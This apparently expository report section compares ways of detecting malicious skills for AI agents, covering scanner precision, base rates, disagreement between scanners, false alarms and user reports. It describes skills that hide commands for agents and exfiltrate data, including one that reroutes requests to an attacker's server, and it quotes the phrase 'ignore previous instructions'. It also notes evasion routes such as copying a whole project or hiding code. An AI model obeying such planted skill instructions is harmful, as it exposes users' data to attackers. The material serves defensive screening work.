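*MalSkills* gives a real example of the base-rate effect. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 popular benign skills, 95% of the detector's flags were correct. On the skills from seven public catalogs, reviewers confirmed 400 of its 620 flags, or 65%. The share of correct flags fell because malicious skills made up half of the test set but well under 1% of the catalogs. It fell even though the detector wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of skills in the catalogs, compared with 5% of the benign skills in the test. At the 5% rate, the detector would have produced about 7,500 false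 flags on the catalogs, and only about one flag in 20 would have been correct.

Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 were on ClawHub, Skills Directory and Skills.sh, which all said they already scanned for security problems. A skill can therefore be unsafe even if it is listed on a hub with a scanner.

Other scanners did worse on the same test set. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 93 of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 22 of the popular benign ones. Skill-Sec-Scan caught only 40 malicious skills and flagged 50 benign ones, so slightly more than half of its flags were wrong.

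Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills using two language models. A small model read each skill in full, and the software picked the five passages that drew the most of that model's attention, on the theory that an agent can't obey a hidden command without attending to it. A stronger model then judged only those passages. The judging cost about $34 for the whole collection, compared with about $76 when the stronger model read every skill in full.

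The researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and judged 131 malicious, 80 to be security tools with both good and bad uses, and 27 harmless. They couldn't agree on the remaining 121. Their reported precision of 83% leaves out the disputed skills and the security tools. Of all 359 flagged skills, 36% were confirmed malicious. If every disputed skill were also malicious, the share would be 70%.

The attention method caught 68 of the 82 malicious skills that posed as ordinary tools, while the same judge caught 37 when it read each skill in full. One of these skills offered stock analysis but included a setting that sent every request through a server the attacker controlled. The setting was a single line, which is easy to miss in a long document.

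A scanner's catch rate can also vary greatly between tests. Cisco's scanner caught nearly all the malicious skills in the *MalSkills* test, but only 10 of the 65 in a comparison by Etteib and colleagues. The *MalSkills* set came from known incidents on ClawHub, while Etteib and colleagues drew theirs from skills that their own methods had flagged, which gave those methods an advantage. The two teams may also have set up the scanner differently. A host should test any scanner on its own catalog before relying on a published figure.

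### Scanners that disagree

Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skill versions: VirusTotal, SkillSpector, and a program that searches for risky patterns in code and text. In total, 35,600 skills had a flag from at least one scanner, 81.9% of them from only one. Just 0.69% of the full collection had flags from all three.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of the much larger group it judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal flagged 12.7%. For 24.3% of the malicious skills, no scanner raised a flag, and ClawHub relied on other information, such as the skill's origin. ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model, not human reviewers, so they can't show which scanner was right.

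A closer look at each flagged skill, by a person or by a model with more information, is a better way to reduce false alarms than blocking a skill only when two scanners agree. A host that required both VirusTotal and SkillSpector to flag a skill would have missed at least 192 of the 206 malicious ones.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested one such step. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and checked whether each one fit the software project around it. An instruction to download and run a program looks alarming by itself, but may be normal in the repository of the tool it installs. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers then examined 18 of the flagged repositories and considered all 18 benign. The check cost at most about a cent per skill.

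Those results suggest that most scanner flags are false alarms, but don't prove that the other 2,872 cases were safe. The check read only excerpts from a few files in each repository. The attacker behind the July 2026 campaign copied a popular project in full, so the malicious skills would probably have seemed to fit the project around them.

### False alarms on tools that people already use

The company Workloft ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings files that it used or could install from a plugin catalog. Alfred and Bob (2026) report in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* that the scan produced 276 findings of high or critical severity, after they set aside thousands of repeated alerts about bundled code. They read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven described real but known risks, and the other 269 were wrong.

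Many of the false alarms came from security work. Some skills quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to tell an agent not to obey it, and the company's own security tools contained the password patterns they were meant to block. Etteib and colleagues saw the same problem with skills that warned users about malware. A strict scanner can therefore penalize the publishers who take security most seriously.

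Workloft then planted 10 harmful skills, and the scanner blocked nine. It would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. If 1% of submissions were harmful, only about 2% of the items blocked at those error rates would be harmful. This was a small test by one company, which had turned off the scanner's optional language model, so other setups may do better. The company treats a block as a reason for human review, not as a final rejection.

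### User reports

Reports from security researchers have a good record, but a platform's removal of a reported skill doesn't prove that the report was correct. The platforms removed all 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* reported as malicious, and Yang and colleagues later found clear malicious intent in only 95 of them.

Ordinary users are less able to spot harm, because they often can't see data theft, the main behavior of 90% of the skills confirmed as malicious in *MalSkills*. Competitors can also file false complaints. None of these studies measured how often users' reports are right, though hosts could publish that figure from their own records.

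Reports may still be the best signal of harm that leaves no trace in the files. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a screening skill can complain to the employer, even though a scanner would find nothing wrong with the skill. That complaint helps only if the host accepts reports from people who never installed the artifact.

### The signals compared

| Signal | Evidence | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|
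| Popularity | Little or no link to malice; exposure rises with it; shows how many people could be hurt | Easy where a host counts raw downloads |
| Ratings | Not tested separately against malice; few reviews per GPT | Easy with fake accounts |
| Publisher history | Flag rates vary widely between publishers; most useful after a first confirmed offense | Moderate: an attacker can start a new account, or buy or steal an old one |
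| Verified identity | Little data for skills | Harder, but possible with false or borrowed documents |
| Shared servers | Linked 19 malicious skills from apparently unrelated authors | Moderate: each account needs its own server |
| Declared permissions | Usually missing or incomplete | Very easy: the author writes them |
| Access found in the files | Scripts and dangerous code execution go with more flags, though not necessarily with malice | Harder, but an attacker can hide code or load it later |
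| Automated scan | Finds many malicious skills, but false alarms are common and scanners often disagree | Moderate: attackers can rewrite or hide what the scanner looks for |
| Fit with the surrounding project | Cleared over 99% of flagged cases in one study | Moderate: an attacker can copy a whole project |
| User reports | Strong record for researchers' reports; accuracy of ordinary users' reports unknown | Easy to file falsely; hard for an attacker to prevent once victims notice |
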